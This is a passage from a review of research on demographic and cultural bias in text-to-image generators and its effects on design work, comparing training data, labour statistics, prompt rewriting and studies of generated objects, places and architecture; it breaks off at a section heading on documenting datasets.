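If every caption said only "engineer", a model that fitted its data would draw women about a fifth of the time. But it would have trouble following a request for a woman engineer, because the captions would not have taught it to distinguish women engineers from men. As a remedy, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

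Their averages exclude cases where the skew changed direction, because the formula makes little sense for them, but these cases include some of the most striking results. Women were 65.2 percent of the supervisors in the training pictures but between 5.6 and 20.9 percent of those that version 1.5 generated. For writers, the share of women rose from 30.2 percent in the training pictures to 79.2 percent under the "face" prompt. The researchers could not explain these reversals, and differences in how often captions mention gender would not obviously produce them.

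### Predicting bias from the data

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested the link between data and output on a much larger scale. They used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. For more than two thousand words that describe people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

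The share of women in the data predicted 64 percent of the variation between words in version 1.1 and 63 percent in version 1.4. Girrbach and colleagues summarize these and similar results for CLIP by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. This figure measures how well the data predict which words have more women than others, not how much of the skew in a typical picture the data cause. A generator that doubled every word's distance from an even split would score 100 percent, even though it amplified every bias.

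The figure could also be too low, because these versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. We therefore know much less about how racial bias passes from data to images than about how gender bias does.

### Three baselines, three verdicts

Seshadri and colleagues compared generated images with the training data. Other researchers compare such images with the workforce or with equal representation of groups, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about bias.

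In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared images from DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics for 43 occupations. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the official figure for only eight occupations with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2's images showed almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers. They showed no Black workers in 72 percent of the occupations, compared with 37 percent for Stable Diffusion.

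However, the two generators' biases only partly matched. For the prompt "person", 70 percent of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men, while 66 percent of Stable Diffusion's showed women. In both, at least 70 percent of the people were white.

Naik and Nushi also compared the generators with Google Image Search, a useful baseline because people used it for the same purposes before generators existed. Earlier research had found that if women made up 50 percent of an occupation's workforce, they would make up about 45 percent of the people in its search results. The generators' images were often much further from the workforce share.

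The next table compares three figures for the percentage of women. The labour statistics are US figures for 2023, as listed in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). The other two columns come from Seshadri and colleagues and cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the "face" prompt.

| Occupation | US workforce | Training pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 31 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
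| Engineer | 16 | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| Pilot | 9 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Scientist | 48 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| Librarian | 84 | 74.4 | 93.4 |
| Surgeon | 22 | 30.2 | 82.0 |

Generated pictures of pilots have 29.1 points too few women compared with equal shares and 9.5 points too few compared with the training data, but 11.9 points too many compared with the US workforce. For chief executives, the pictures are off in the same direction on all three baselines, so a developer could tell which way to correct them without choosing a baseline.

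The training images, which came from the web, exaggerated gender inequality among chief executives and scientists, but not among engineers and pilots, where women made up a larger share of the images than of the workforce.

Labour statistics are also an imperfect benchmark, because one job title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. "Cleaner" could refer to janitors, about 29 percent of whom are women in the United States, or to maids and housekeepers, about 89 percent of whom are. Gupta and Brown use a weighted average of 46 percent, which describes neither group. Similarly, "scientist" covers both physicists, about 20 percent of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75 percent of whom are. A US figure is also an odd standard for a generator that people use worldwide.

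The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing generated pictures with the training set shows what the model adds, while comparing them with labour statistics shows whether they would mislead someone about who does a job today. Equal shares suit someone who doesn't want pictures to discourage anyone from a career. Data feminism gives a reason not to stop at labour statistics, because past exclusion helped to produce them. But this doesn't mean every set of pictures should be evenly split. An illustrator of a report on discrimination in aviation, for example, would have good reason to show mostly male pilots.

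### Experiments on captions, encoders and tuning

Comparing a finished image generator with its training data can't fully separate the causes of bias. Researchers can separate them better by training several models that differ in only one respect.

In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) did this for captions. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.1 further on one million pictures, then repeated the process with the same pictures in the same order but different captions. They tested the resulting models on 150 occupations and found that the distribution of key terms in the captions strongly influenced gender bias in the output. Because only the captions differed, this is more direct evidence than Seshadri and colleagues had. But all the models had already learned from LAION's captions, so although the experiment shows that new captions can shift a bias,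 it doesn't show that they can remove it.

The text encoder's contribution is harder to assess. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the encoder from CLIP, whose training data are secret, so Seshadri and colleagues could not say how much it contributed. There is some reason to suspect that it adds to the bias. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) cites research by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP tended to match the plain label "person" to white and male faces, and other faces to labels that named their race or gender, which resembles the caption writers' habit.

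Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied both the training pictures and the encoder. They studied unsafe content, such as violence and nudity, so their results apply to demographic bias only by analogy. They trained the same model on datasets in which 0, 1.2, 5 or 9.6 percent of the pictures were unsafe, and tested each version on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which were meant to elicit unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe output was 16.6, 20.6, 25.5 and 26.4 percent respectively.

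The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. Training on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 percent unsafe output when they were part of a dataset of about 8 million and 26.2 percent when they were part of a dataset of 1 million. If demographic bias works in the same way, adding a fixed number of pictures of women engineers would reduce bias less in a larger dataset.

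Removing every training picture that the safety software flagged did not eliminate unsafe output. Even with a stricter filter that combined four safety models, 13.6 percent of the output was unsafe. The researchers suggest that the model can combine harmless elements into something harmful. The encoder also had an effect of its own. When the training pictures were clean, replacing the standard encoder with one designed for safety reduced unsafe output from 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

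Later tuning undid some of the benefit. When the researchers tuned the cleanest model on a small set of attractive pictures, all safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. They think the tuning may have made the model better at drawing everything, including unsafe scenes. Developers often tune generators on attractive pictures, so someone who audits only the main dataset could miss a large change in the model's output.

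*No Safe Dose* also calls the rise from 1.2 percent unsafe pictures in the training data to 20.6 percent in the output a 17-fold amplification. This repeats the mistake Seshadri and colleagues warned against, because most of the test prompts asked for unsafe content and most training captions presumably did not. With ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the output was unsafe, whichever dataset the model was trained on.

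### Hidden changes to the prompt

Companies can change who appears in the pictures without changing the model at all. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated pictures for 30 prompts, most of them professions, with two Stable Diffusion models, Meta's Emu and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. These are some of their figures for the percentage of women:

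| Profession | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade | Emu | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 | 0 | 12 | 82 |
| Surgeon | 2 | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Chief executive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 78 |
| Scientist | 4 | 0 | 32 | 76 |

DALL-E 3 showed more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts, probably because OpenAI's system rewrote the prompts before generating the images. The system returned its rewritten text, which showed that it had expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a person who was "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender". When Hammad and Sowah asked it not to modify the prompt, it rewrote that request too and specified a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

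Generators usually follow an explicit instruction about gender. When Seshadri and colleagues used captions that mentioned gender as prompts, Stable Diffusion drew the matching gender 98 percent of the time. If DALL-E 3 is similar, its results mostly reflect the text that OpenAI's system added to the prompts and are weak evidence about the training pictures. Hammad and Sowah could not test this because they had no way to switch off the prompt rewriting.

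The skew toward women may also not hold in general. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias in English and German prompts, found a roughly equal gender split in DALL-E 3's images. The studies used different lists of occupations, and OpenAI may have changed its system between the tests.

Emu's pictures seemed to depend on the country of the user's phone number. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani number to ask for a picture of a politician, 86 percent of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag, and a Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags. This could make pictures more relevant to people outside the United States, but a user might not want her pictures to be based on a guess about her nationality.

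Google's Gemini is the best-known case of a correction going wrong. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced female popes and racially diverse soldiers of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pictures to a design that was meant to promote diversity but that Google applied where it did not fit. The design put more people from minoritized groups in the pictures but made their depiction worse, since a Black Wehrmacht soldier obscures whom the Nazi state persecuted.

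*Beyond Overcorrection* offers a benchmark, DivBench, that measures both kinds of error. Twenty of its 60 prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open, and the other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", imply a gender or a race. A generator loses marks if it shows too narrow a range of people for the open prompts, or people who don't fit the implied gender or race for the others.

Most of the generators tested, including Google's Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, showed too narrow a range of people but rarely showed the wrong ones. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range but made more errors like Gemini's. The researchers then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race at random widened the range but caused errors. Having a language model first decide which traits a prompt left open worked better, and writing those traits into the prompt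 worked best.

Gemini's failure is therefore an argument against rewriting prompts without considering context, but not a good argument against rewriting them in general. Someone still has to decide what the context requires. DivBench counts an image of a woman as an error for the prompt "president of the United States" because no woman has held the office. That rule is right for a history book, but not for a child who wants a picture of herself as president.

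Hidden prompt rewriting also gives users no say in the result. OpenAI decided who should appear in response to "A Doctor", and a user who saw only the picture would not know about that decision.

### What newer generators produce

Newer models have not steadily become more balanced. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion:

| Version | Men in pictures (%) | Average distance from an even split (points) | Average shortfall of women against US workforce (points) |
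|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.1 | 77.3 | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| XL | 81.0 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1 | 29.1 | 20.4 |

The newest version, 3 Medium, matched the workforce more closely than version 1.5 did, mainly because it showed more women in jobs that women usually hold, but it came no closer to equal shares. The share of people whom the software labelled white rose slightly, from 56.7 percent in version 1.5 to 62.0 percent in 3 Medium.

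Gupta and Brown's figures may overstate the share of men. They report that at least 76 percent of the teachers in version 1.5's pictures were men, while Seshadri and colleagues found that 58 to 87 percent of the same model's teachers were women, depending on the prompt. The two studies' prompts differed, but the labelling is a more likely cause of such a large gap. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single clear face. Gupta and Brown used a program called DeepFace, set to give an answer even if it couldn't find a face, and one of them checked just 50 of its labels by eye. Their comparisons between versions may still be useful, since the same program labelled all the pictures.

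Balestri tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Both companies may have changed their products since. He generated 1,600 pictures with each, using four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. The table shows the percentage of women.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
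|---|---|---|
| A human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| An individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| A person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| Someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

DeepFace labelled about 96 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 percent of those in GPT Image's as white. It labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black. These labels may exaggerate the uniformity, because Balestri also measured skin colour and found a wider range in Gemini's images than in GPT Image's. Even so, Gemini's generator showed very little diversity in response to an open-ended prompt, two years after Google paused Gemini for showing diversity where it didn't belong.

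Any single measurement is unreliable, because the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. An auditor who used only "a human being" would conclude that GPT Image draws almost only men, while one who used only "someone" would conclude that it favours women. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the cause is the training data, later tuning or hidden rewriting of prompts.

Research on racial bias in generated images still has large gaps. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), few researchers have studied how a surname in a prompt affects the race of the person in the picture.

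### Are image generators "status quo machines"?

Klein and D'Ignazio call AI models "status quo machines", meaning both that the models reproduce existing conditions and that they favour the centre of a probability distribution. For image generators, these claims can conflict. A generator that exactly reproduced its training data would draw women in about a fifth of its pictures of engineers, while one that always chose the most likely gender would draw no women at all.

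Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually produced pictures that were more uniform than its training data. Women were 23 percent of the programmers in its training pictures and at most 1 percent of those it generated. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models also often produce homogeneous pictures, with examples as simple as the colour of an apple. Brack and colleagues found that training on long, detailed captions made pictures blander and less varied when the prompt was short.

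The narrowing does not occur with every kind of prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, the proportions in the output were close to those in the data. Some of the narrowing results from a deliberate choice by developers, who commonly use a technique called guidance. It exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step of noise removal, which makes the picture fit the prompt better but reduces variety. Seshadri and colleagues did not measure how much guidance contributed to the bias they found.

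The claim that generated images reproduce existing conditions is weaker. Women hold 31 percent of chief executive jobs in the United States but appeared in 1.4 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of chief executives with the "face" prompt, so matching the real share would have been a large improvement. DALL-E 3 overrepresented women instead. Hammad and Sowah found them in 73 percent of its pictures of pilots, although they cite a survey in which women were 5.8 percent of airline pilots. Gemini's pictures of a "person" were nearly all of women, which doesn't match any national population either.

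Klein and D'Ignazio think the models can be useful despite this tendency. They draw on the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who points out that climate models predict a probable future so that people can act to prevent it. Biased output could likewise show people what needs to change in the world. Stable Diffusion's pictures are a poor guide to this unless someone first separates the effects of bias in society from those of caption writers' habits.

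## What happens when designers use image generators?

Image generators have default styles, users and settings for the objects they draw, so designers who work from generated pictures have to accept those defaults or work against them. Researchers have measured the defaults for cars, sofas, houses and clothes. The defaults could plausibly affect finished products, but hardly anyone has tested this by comparing designs made with and without a generator.

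### How training data can shape a chair

A designer who types "a chair" does not specify its material or price, the country it is for, or who will sit in it. The generator fills in these details based on training pictures with similar captions. Many of those pictures show products for sale, since shopping platforms are among the biggest sources in LAION-5B. A filter that scores images for beauty may also have removed the plainer ones.

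The wording of captions probably matters too. Caption writers tend to mention a mechanic's gender when the mechanic is a woman. They may likewise write "chair" under an ordinary dining chair but name the region and maker of a carved Ashanti stool. The word "chair" alone would then appear mostly with pictures of dining chairs. The chair example is only an analogy, because the research on captions covered occupations.

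*GeoDiv* (2026), a study of how image generators draw everyday things in different countries, found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 tended to draw brown, cushioned chairs with solid backs. The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to draw wooden chairs with slatted backs. A designer who wants something new may find these defaults tiresome, but they do little harm and matter less than defaults about who an object is for.

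### Laptops for women and sofas for men

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough measurements of generated objects. The study used five image generators to make pictures of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks, with no people in them. Each product had one neutral prompt and nine that named a group of users, such as "car for women". Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. An OpenAI model labelled features such as colour and body type, and a human checker agreed with 92.3 percent of the labels in a sample.

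To compare two sets of pictures, the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each feature. If P and Q are the shares of each colour in the two sets, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of colours and 1 if they have no colour in common. These are the average differences between the pictures for each group and those for the neutral prompt:

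| Group named in the prompt | Difference from neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Elderly people | 0.302 |
| Women | 0.295 |
| Latinx people | 0.291 |
| Black people | 0.284 |
| Young adults | 0.270 |
| Asian people | 0.269 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| White people | 0.234 |
| Middle-aged people | 0.222 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that "neutral" products most resemble those for middle-aged white men. The evidence is weakest for gender, because products for men were closer to neutral than products for women in four of the generators but further from it in Flux.2 Pro. The resemblance could also arise because shops rarely advertise a toaster "for middle-aged people" or "for White people", so those words may have little effect on the picture. That would still make these customers a kind of default, since shops would seldom need to name them, but it wouldn't show that anyone designed the neutral toaster for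 them.

The stereotypes are easier to interpret. All 20 of Flux's laptops for women were rose gold, and all 20 of its sofas for men were charcoal gray. GPT Image-1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown and printed "Black is Beautiful" on cups. Two generators responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups, which the researchers call the most extreme bias they found. That seems harsh, because a menstrual cup is a fairly natural reading of the phrase.

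Choi and colleagues also report 852 cases in which all 20 pictures shared a feature. That is 26.6 percent of 3,200, the total if each of the eight features recorded for a picture is counted separately for every combination of generator, product and group. They describe it as 26.6 percent of the combinations themselves, but there are only 400 of those, even counting the neutral prompts. One of the eight features is whether the product has any text on it, so some of the 852 cases may be harmless, such as 20 backpacks that all lack text.

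The researchers say that differences between groups become a problem when a generator exaggerates people's real preferences. They did not measure those preferences, so they could not show how much the generator exaggerated them, though it is reasonable to doubt that every woman wants a rose-gold laptop. They also had no access to the training data.

Asking for less stereotyping had mixed results. In a smaller test on cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 30.9 percent on average. Within each group, Flux's pictures became slightly more varied. Those from GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image became more uniform, so a designer who adds the phrase may get much the same car for everyone. The change in variety was not statistically significant across the three generators.

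### Three toys and a designer's own stereotypes

In *Reflexive Data Curation*, Arzberger, Lupetti and Giaccardi (2024) used gender stereotypes as design material. The title refers to choosing and labelling data to notice one's own assumptions. Anne Arzberger, a designer and researcher at TU Delft in the Netherlands, built small datasets that deliberately contained her ideas of masculine and feminine. She then used them to design three "queer toys", which fit neither category. She chose toys because manufacturers market most of them to either boys or girls.

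For the robo-doll, she started from the idea that robots are for boys and dolls are for girls. She collected 60 to 80 pictures from searches for neutral terms such as "architecture" and "household tools", added pictures of boys' and girls' toys, and photographed objects around her. She quickly labelled each picture masculine or feminine and used the labelled pictures to train a classifier in Teachable Machine, a simple web tool. She then ran her sketches through the classifier and revised them, aiming for a score of 50 percent masculine and 50 percent feminine.

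One sketch with a masculine body and a feminine head scored 34 percent masculine and 66 percent feminine. Arzberger built wooden versions of the most promising designs, with interchangeable arms, legs and capes, and tested them in front of the camera. The cape was less ambiguous than she had intended, and the prototypes never quite reached the balance she wanted.

A sketch of a toy may score near the middle because it looks equally masculine and feminine, or because it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier has only two labels and has to divide 100 percent between them whatever the picture shows. Some of the associations also came from people other than Arzberger, because the tool builds on a model that others had already trained. The three researchers acknowledge this but think the source of the associations doesn't matter, as long as the score makes the designer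 reflect.

The other two toys were designed with StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator that learns from pictures without captions. For the dino-unicorn, Arzberger searched for plush toys and kept the dinosaurs and unicorns that best fitted her stereotypes, such as pink unicorns and dark dinosaurs with sharp teeth. She had roughly 100 pictures of each and made altered copies to bring the total to 300–400, then used the set to retrain a model already trained on bird illustrations.

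Arzberger's first results were too strange to recognise as toys, so she trained the model for longer. StyleGAN represents each picture as a point in a mathematical space, and moving gradually from one point to another produces the pictures in between. Arzberger moved from dinosaurs to unicorns in this way and sewed a plush toy inspired by the results. It combined dinosaur features in feminine colours with unicorn features in darker, bluish ones.

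For the hair-drill, she trained StyleGAN on toy drills for six hours and then on toy hairdryers for half an hour. The results still looked like things to hold and point, but their purpose was no longer clear. She liked this because it left children to decide how to play with the object. When she used glass vases instead of hairdryers, the results still looked like drills but had nothing to grip or press, so she abandoned them. The final toy was simple and made mostly of plywood.

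Arzberger was surprised that she could assign a gender to a building or an abstract painting within seconds. She also noticed that she had added red fabric to make a toy more feminine, although she might have used red to make a car more masculine. The three researchers derive three tactics from the experiments:

- Autoconfrontation means training a classifier on one's own judgements and letting it score one's designs.
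- Change of perspective means using the model's output to look at one's categories from outside, as Arzberger did with the pictures between dinosaur and unicorn.
- Clash of expectations means treating an unwelcome result as a reason to ask what one had assumed.

The study shows, on a small scale, that the choice of data can change a design, since half an hour with hairdryer data visibly changed the drills. It can't show that the method makes designers less biased, because its only participant was already interested in feminism and wrote the paper with two colleagues. The study also had no comparison with a designer who used only a sketchbook, and the researchers admit that an ordinary design process might have led to similar toys. They also say that people who weren't involved may not find the toys ambiguous. The paper reports no test with children.

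It is also unclear how far the method applies to commercial generators. Arzberger knew what was in her datasets because she had chosen the pictures herself. A designer using Midjourney can examine only the output, so a surprising toy might reflect the designer's assumptions, the company's data or the wording of the prompt.

### What South Asian participants saw

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked people who knew South Asian cultures well to judge generated pictures of those cultures. The four researchers, all at Google, recruited 15 people with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in fields such as museums and the arts, and ten qualified through their own experience of the culture.

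Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed what makes a representation good or bad. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120 and ran on four generators, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. In the second session, each participant examined pictures for four or five prompts. The researchers identified three kinds of failure:

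- The generators failed to recognise some cultural subjects. They imitated Monet and Picasso well but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. Buildings from the Mughal empire came out looking Ottoman, Middle Eastern or even East Asian.
- They fell back on dominant cultures. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. "South Asia" produced what Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw as India, and most pictures of Indian houses of worship left out the country's other religions in favour of Hinduism.
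- They repeated clichés. A prompt about people spending the day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with rickshaws. A Pakistani participant missed the city's markets, old frescoes and carved woodwork.

An outsider could easily overlook the second failure. An auditor who counted pictures as "Western" or "South Asian" would have recorded an Indian-looking family as a success, but a Bangladeshi participant could see that the family was from the wrong country. This supports data feminism's preference for local knowledge. Local knowledge also has gaps, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants all spoke English and were probably mostly urban and upper-class. The researchers did not recruit systematically by caste or class.

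The study does not estimate how often the generators failed, because each participant saw only four pictures per prompt. The researchers also chose which pictures to show, so they call the study "community-centered" rather than participatory. Participants had a say only in how to judge the generators, not in how companies built them.

### Later measurements of clothes and places

Newer generators still produce some of these clichés. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. In 28.4 percent of the 2,060 pictures, people wore traditional clothes, some of them impractical for the activity. This was especially common for nationalities from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. A fashion designer who uses such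 pictures to learn what people wear in those regions could easily be misled.

Generators may also associate wealth with Western places and poverty with other places. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that 99 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of places described with positive words such as "rich" or "beautiful" had Western settings, compared with 33 percent for places described as "poor" or "ugly". Google's image search was less skewed, with Western settings in about 62 percent of results for positive descriptions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, however, so its results are weak evidence about current products.

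More recent generators have similar defaults. *GeoDiv* found that cars in pictures of Nigeria and Egypt were usually on unpaved ground, even in those from FLUX.1, which otherwise put cars on paved roads. Houses in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates nearly always had flat roofs. Flat roofs are common in both countries, so the main problem is that the pictures show so few other kinds of roof.

Image generators seem to default to American imagery when a prompt names no country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five generators on six countries and found that such prompts produced modern-looking pictures that resembled those for the United States. It also found that people could judge a picture to be worse after repeated editing even though its automatic score stayed the same or rose. A developer who relied on automatic scores such as CLIP's could therefore miss a loss of cultural detail that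 people notice.

Two small studies of Chinese users suggest that image generators can give designers too little of a culture or a caricature of it. In *I Recall the Past* (2025), people who tried to recreate places they remembered got mostly European-looking buildings. In *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a participant asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles and got lanterns, a lot of red and exaggerated roof brackets. "This is too Western," the participant said, comparing it to a building from the underworld. The complaint makes sense if the picture showed an outsider's idea of China.

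### Do generators know architecture?

Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, measured how accurately image generators depict architecture, a field with fairly strict rules. In January 2025 they gave five commercial generators 30 prompts for architectural styles and details, and collected four pictures for each prompt. Two architectural historians judged whether each picture was correct. On average, 42 percent were, ranging from 32 percent for Microsoft's generator to 52 percent for Google's Imagen 3.

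Prompts for common styles and details produced an average of 2.05 correct pictures out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare ones. This fits the idea that generators do better on subjects that appear more often in their training data. But the researchers defined rarity by how common a term is in architectural history, not by counting pictures in a dataset, and only five prompts were in the rare group. Most of the prompts were for European and American architecture, so the study can't show whether generators do worse on buildings from elsewhere.

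The generators drew Corinthian capitals, the leafy tops of classical columns, correctly 95 percent of the time. They drew the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals correctly only 5 percent of the time, and often made the mistake of adding Corinthian leaves. Rarity doesn't explain this difference either, because all three types are very well known. Magrill and colleagues found too much ornament in many other pictures. They suggest that poor labelling of the training pictures may be partly responsible, but they could not check this.

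An architect would notice that leaves do not belong on a Doric column, but a student might not, and a client who likes the picture may ask for them. These effects on teaching and building are plausible, but Magrill and colleagues did not test them. Measured studies of interiors are even scarcer, and most cover single pieces of furniture.

### Can users change the defaults?

*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool built to let users see and change what the paper calls a model's worldview, the associations the model has learned from its data. A user enters a prompt, and Stable Diffusion generates five pictures. Software then estimates the gender, race and age of the people in them and displays the results as bar charts.

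The user can ask for equal shares of each group, shares that match the US population, a partial move toward equal shares, or particular groups. For each picture, the program randomly picks a gender, a race and an age according to the chosen shares. It then steers the removal of noise toward those traits, which changes the people but keeps most of the composition.

Eighteen people from ten countries tried the tool, including designers, artists and programmers. Five chose US population shares, five chose particular groups, and four could not decide between equal shares and US population shares because they were unsure whether to show an ideal world or the real one. A Kenyan user who had struggled to make birthday posters of his friends called the tool a "game changer" because he could ask directly for people who looked like them.

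The tool was much less useful for places. The same Kenyan user asked for a Maasai warrior in Nairobi and got savanna instead of a skyline. An Egyptian designer who makes architectural renderings found that Stable Diffusion drew the temple of Karnak badly, and he blamed the way European colonisers had documented Egypt's heritage. The tool could not help either user because it changes only gender, race and age. Other users asked for controls for background, body type, clothing and wealth, and one pointed out that such a list could be endless.

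The tool also handled pictures of people poorly. Users noticed obvious mistakes in the race labels, and edited faces often looked worse. When a designer asked for equal shares of each demographic group in pictures of children doing science experiments, one child became an older woman, because the setting applied to age as well. Equal racial shares were impossible because there were five pictures and seven racial categories. The software also recognised only two genders, so the tool reproduced one of the classifications that data feminism rejects.

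De Simone and colleagues made the choice visible, unlike companies that rewrite prompts without telling users. One participant said that leaving the defaults alone should be a conscious decision too. Another worried that brands would use the tool to look diverse without hiring anyone.

Rewriting the prompt can change how image generators depict objects and places as well as people. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion XL's four pictures of an "African house" were nearly identical. After a language model rewrote the prompt, the new pictures showed a wider range of African styles. The method worked less well for an "Iraqi car". Some rewritten prompts led to pictures with nothing Iraqi about them, such as a car on a mountain road, and one produced a futuristic supercar in the desert.

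### Two critical studies from 2025

In *My more-than-human digital twin* (2025), Jane Prophet describes trying to make a video self-portrait with RunwayML, a commercial generator. Prophet is a white British artist who was about 60 at the time. Text prompts did not produce anyone who looked like her, so she trained a custom character on photographs of herself. The pictures reliably showed a white woman, but she was usually too young and too feminine. Whenever the prompt included "woman", the hands had perfect manicures and wedding rings.

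The voices followed a similar pattern. RunwayML offered 19, and the only one it described as "authoritative" was masculine, while both "pleasant" ones were feminine. Prophet cloned her own voice instead. She links the pictures to biases in LAION's data because RunwayML builds on Stable Diffusion, but she did not test the connection. Her account is good evidence of how much work it took one artist to get past the defaults, but not of how often others have the same trouble.

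In *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. They chose prompts that contrasted privilege and disadvantage, such as wealth and poverty or citizens and immigrants. They interpreted the pictures at the level of the individuals shown, the institutions behind the generator, and systems such as racism and capitalism. They conclude that the default person is white, able-bodied and masculine-presenting, and that the pictures favour European and North American culture.

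The researchers' interest in disability is welcome, because most audits count only gender, race and age. Their conclusion about men also fits Gupta and Brown's measurements of the same generator. Their inference from the pictures to capitalism is harder to check. Close reading can connect a picture to a history of similar pictures, but it can't establish whether the cause was a company's priorities, the scraped captions or the prompt. Jääskeläinen and colleagues nevertheless recommend strong measures that would require evidence of who caused the harm, including criminal liability for harm from generated imagery.

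### An illustration: "a modern kitchen"

The following example is invented. Suppose that a housing association wants new kitchens for its flats, and a designer begins by typing "a modern kitchen" into a generator. She might apply data feminism's seven principles like this:

| Principle | What the designer might do |
|---|---|
| Examine power | Ask who supplied the pictures. If they came mainly from kitchen shops, they probably show what the shops wanted to sell. |
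| Challenge power | Give tenants the right to reject a layout, not only to comment on it. |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Build a full-size cardboard model and ask tenants to try it, including someone who uses a wheelchair. |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question the contrast between "modern" and "traditional", since a new kitchen can have a clay oven. |
| Embrace pluralism | Ask tenants to describe how they cook, and use their words in the prompts. |
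| Consider context | Add the country, the climate, the fuel and the budget to the prompt. |
| Make labor visible | Show where people will wash up, dry clothes and keep the rubbish, and pay tenants for their time. |

Adding context takes the least work of these steps and would probably change the pictures most. It could also bring in clichés, as "Iraqi car" and "Peshawar" did, so the designer would need someone who knows the place to check the results. She would learn more about reach and space from the cardboard model than from any generated picture, and the model would be just as useful if she had drawn the kitchen by hand. None of the principles would settle every disagreement. If one tenant wants a high worktop and another needs a low one, the designer has to choose between them or find the money for an adjustable one.

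## Can a dataset be built on feminist principles?

People have built datasets that follow several of data feminism's principles, but the examples below are tiny compared with the billions of pictures behind image generators. Each of the main remedies changes something different:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What later users know about the data | Staff time and slower collection | Long use in archives, little testing on AI data |
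| Consent and pay | Who appears, and whether each person agreed | About 11 dollars a picture in one project, plus overheads | Good for testing models, much weaker for training them |
| Community control | Who decides what to collect and what it is for | Years of work with each community | Useful tools for text and speech, with uneven results |
| Refusal | Whether anyone collects the data at all | The benefits of being counted | Works where the builder needs people's cooperation |

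### Writing down what is in a dataset

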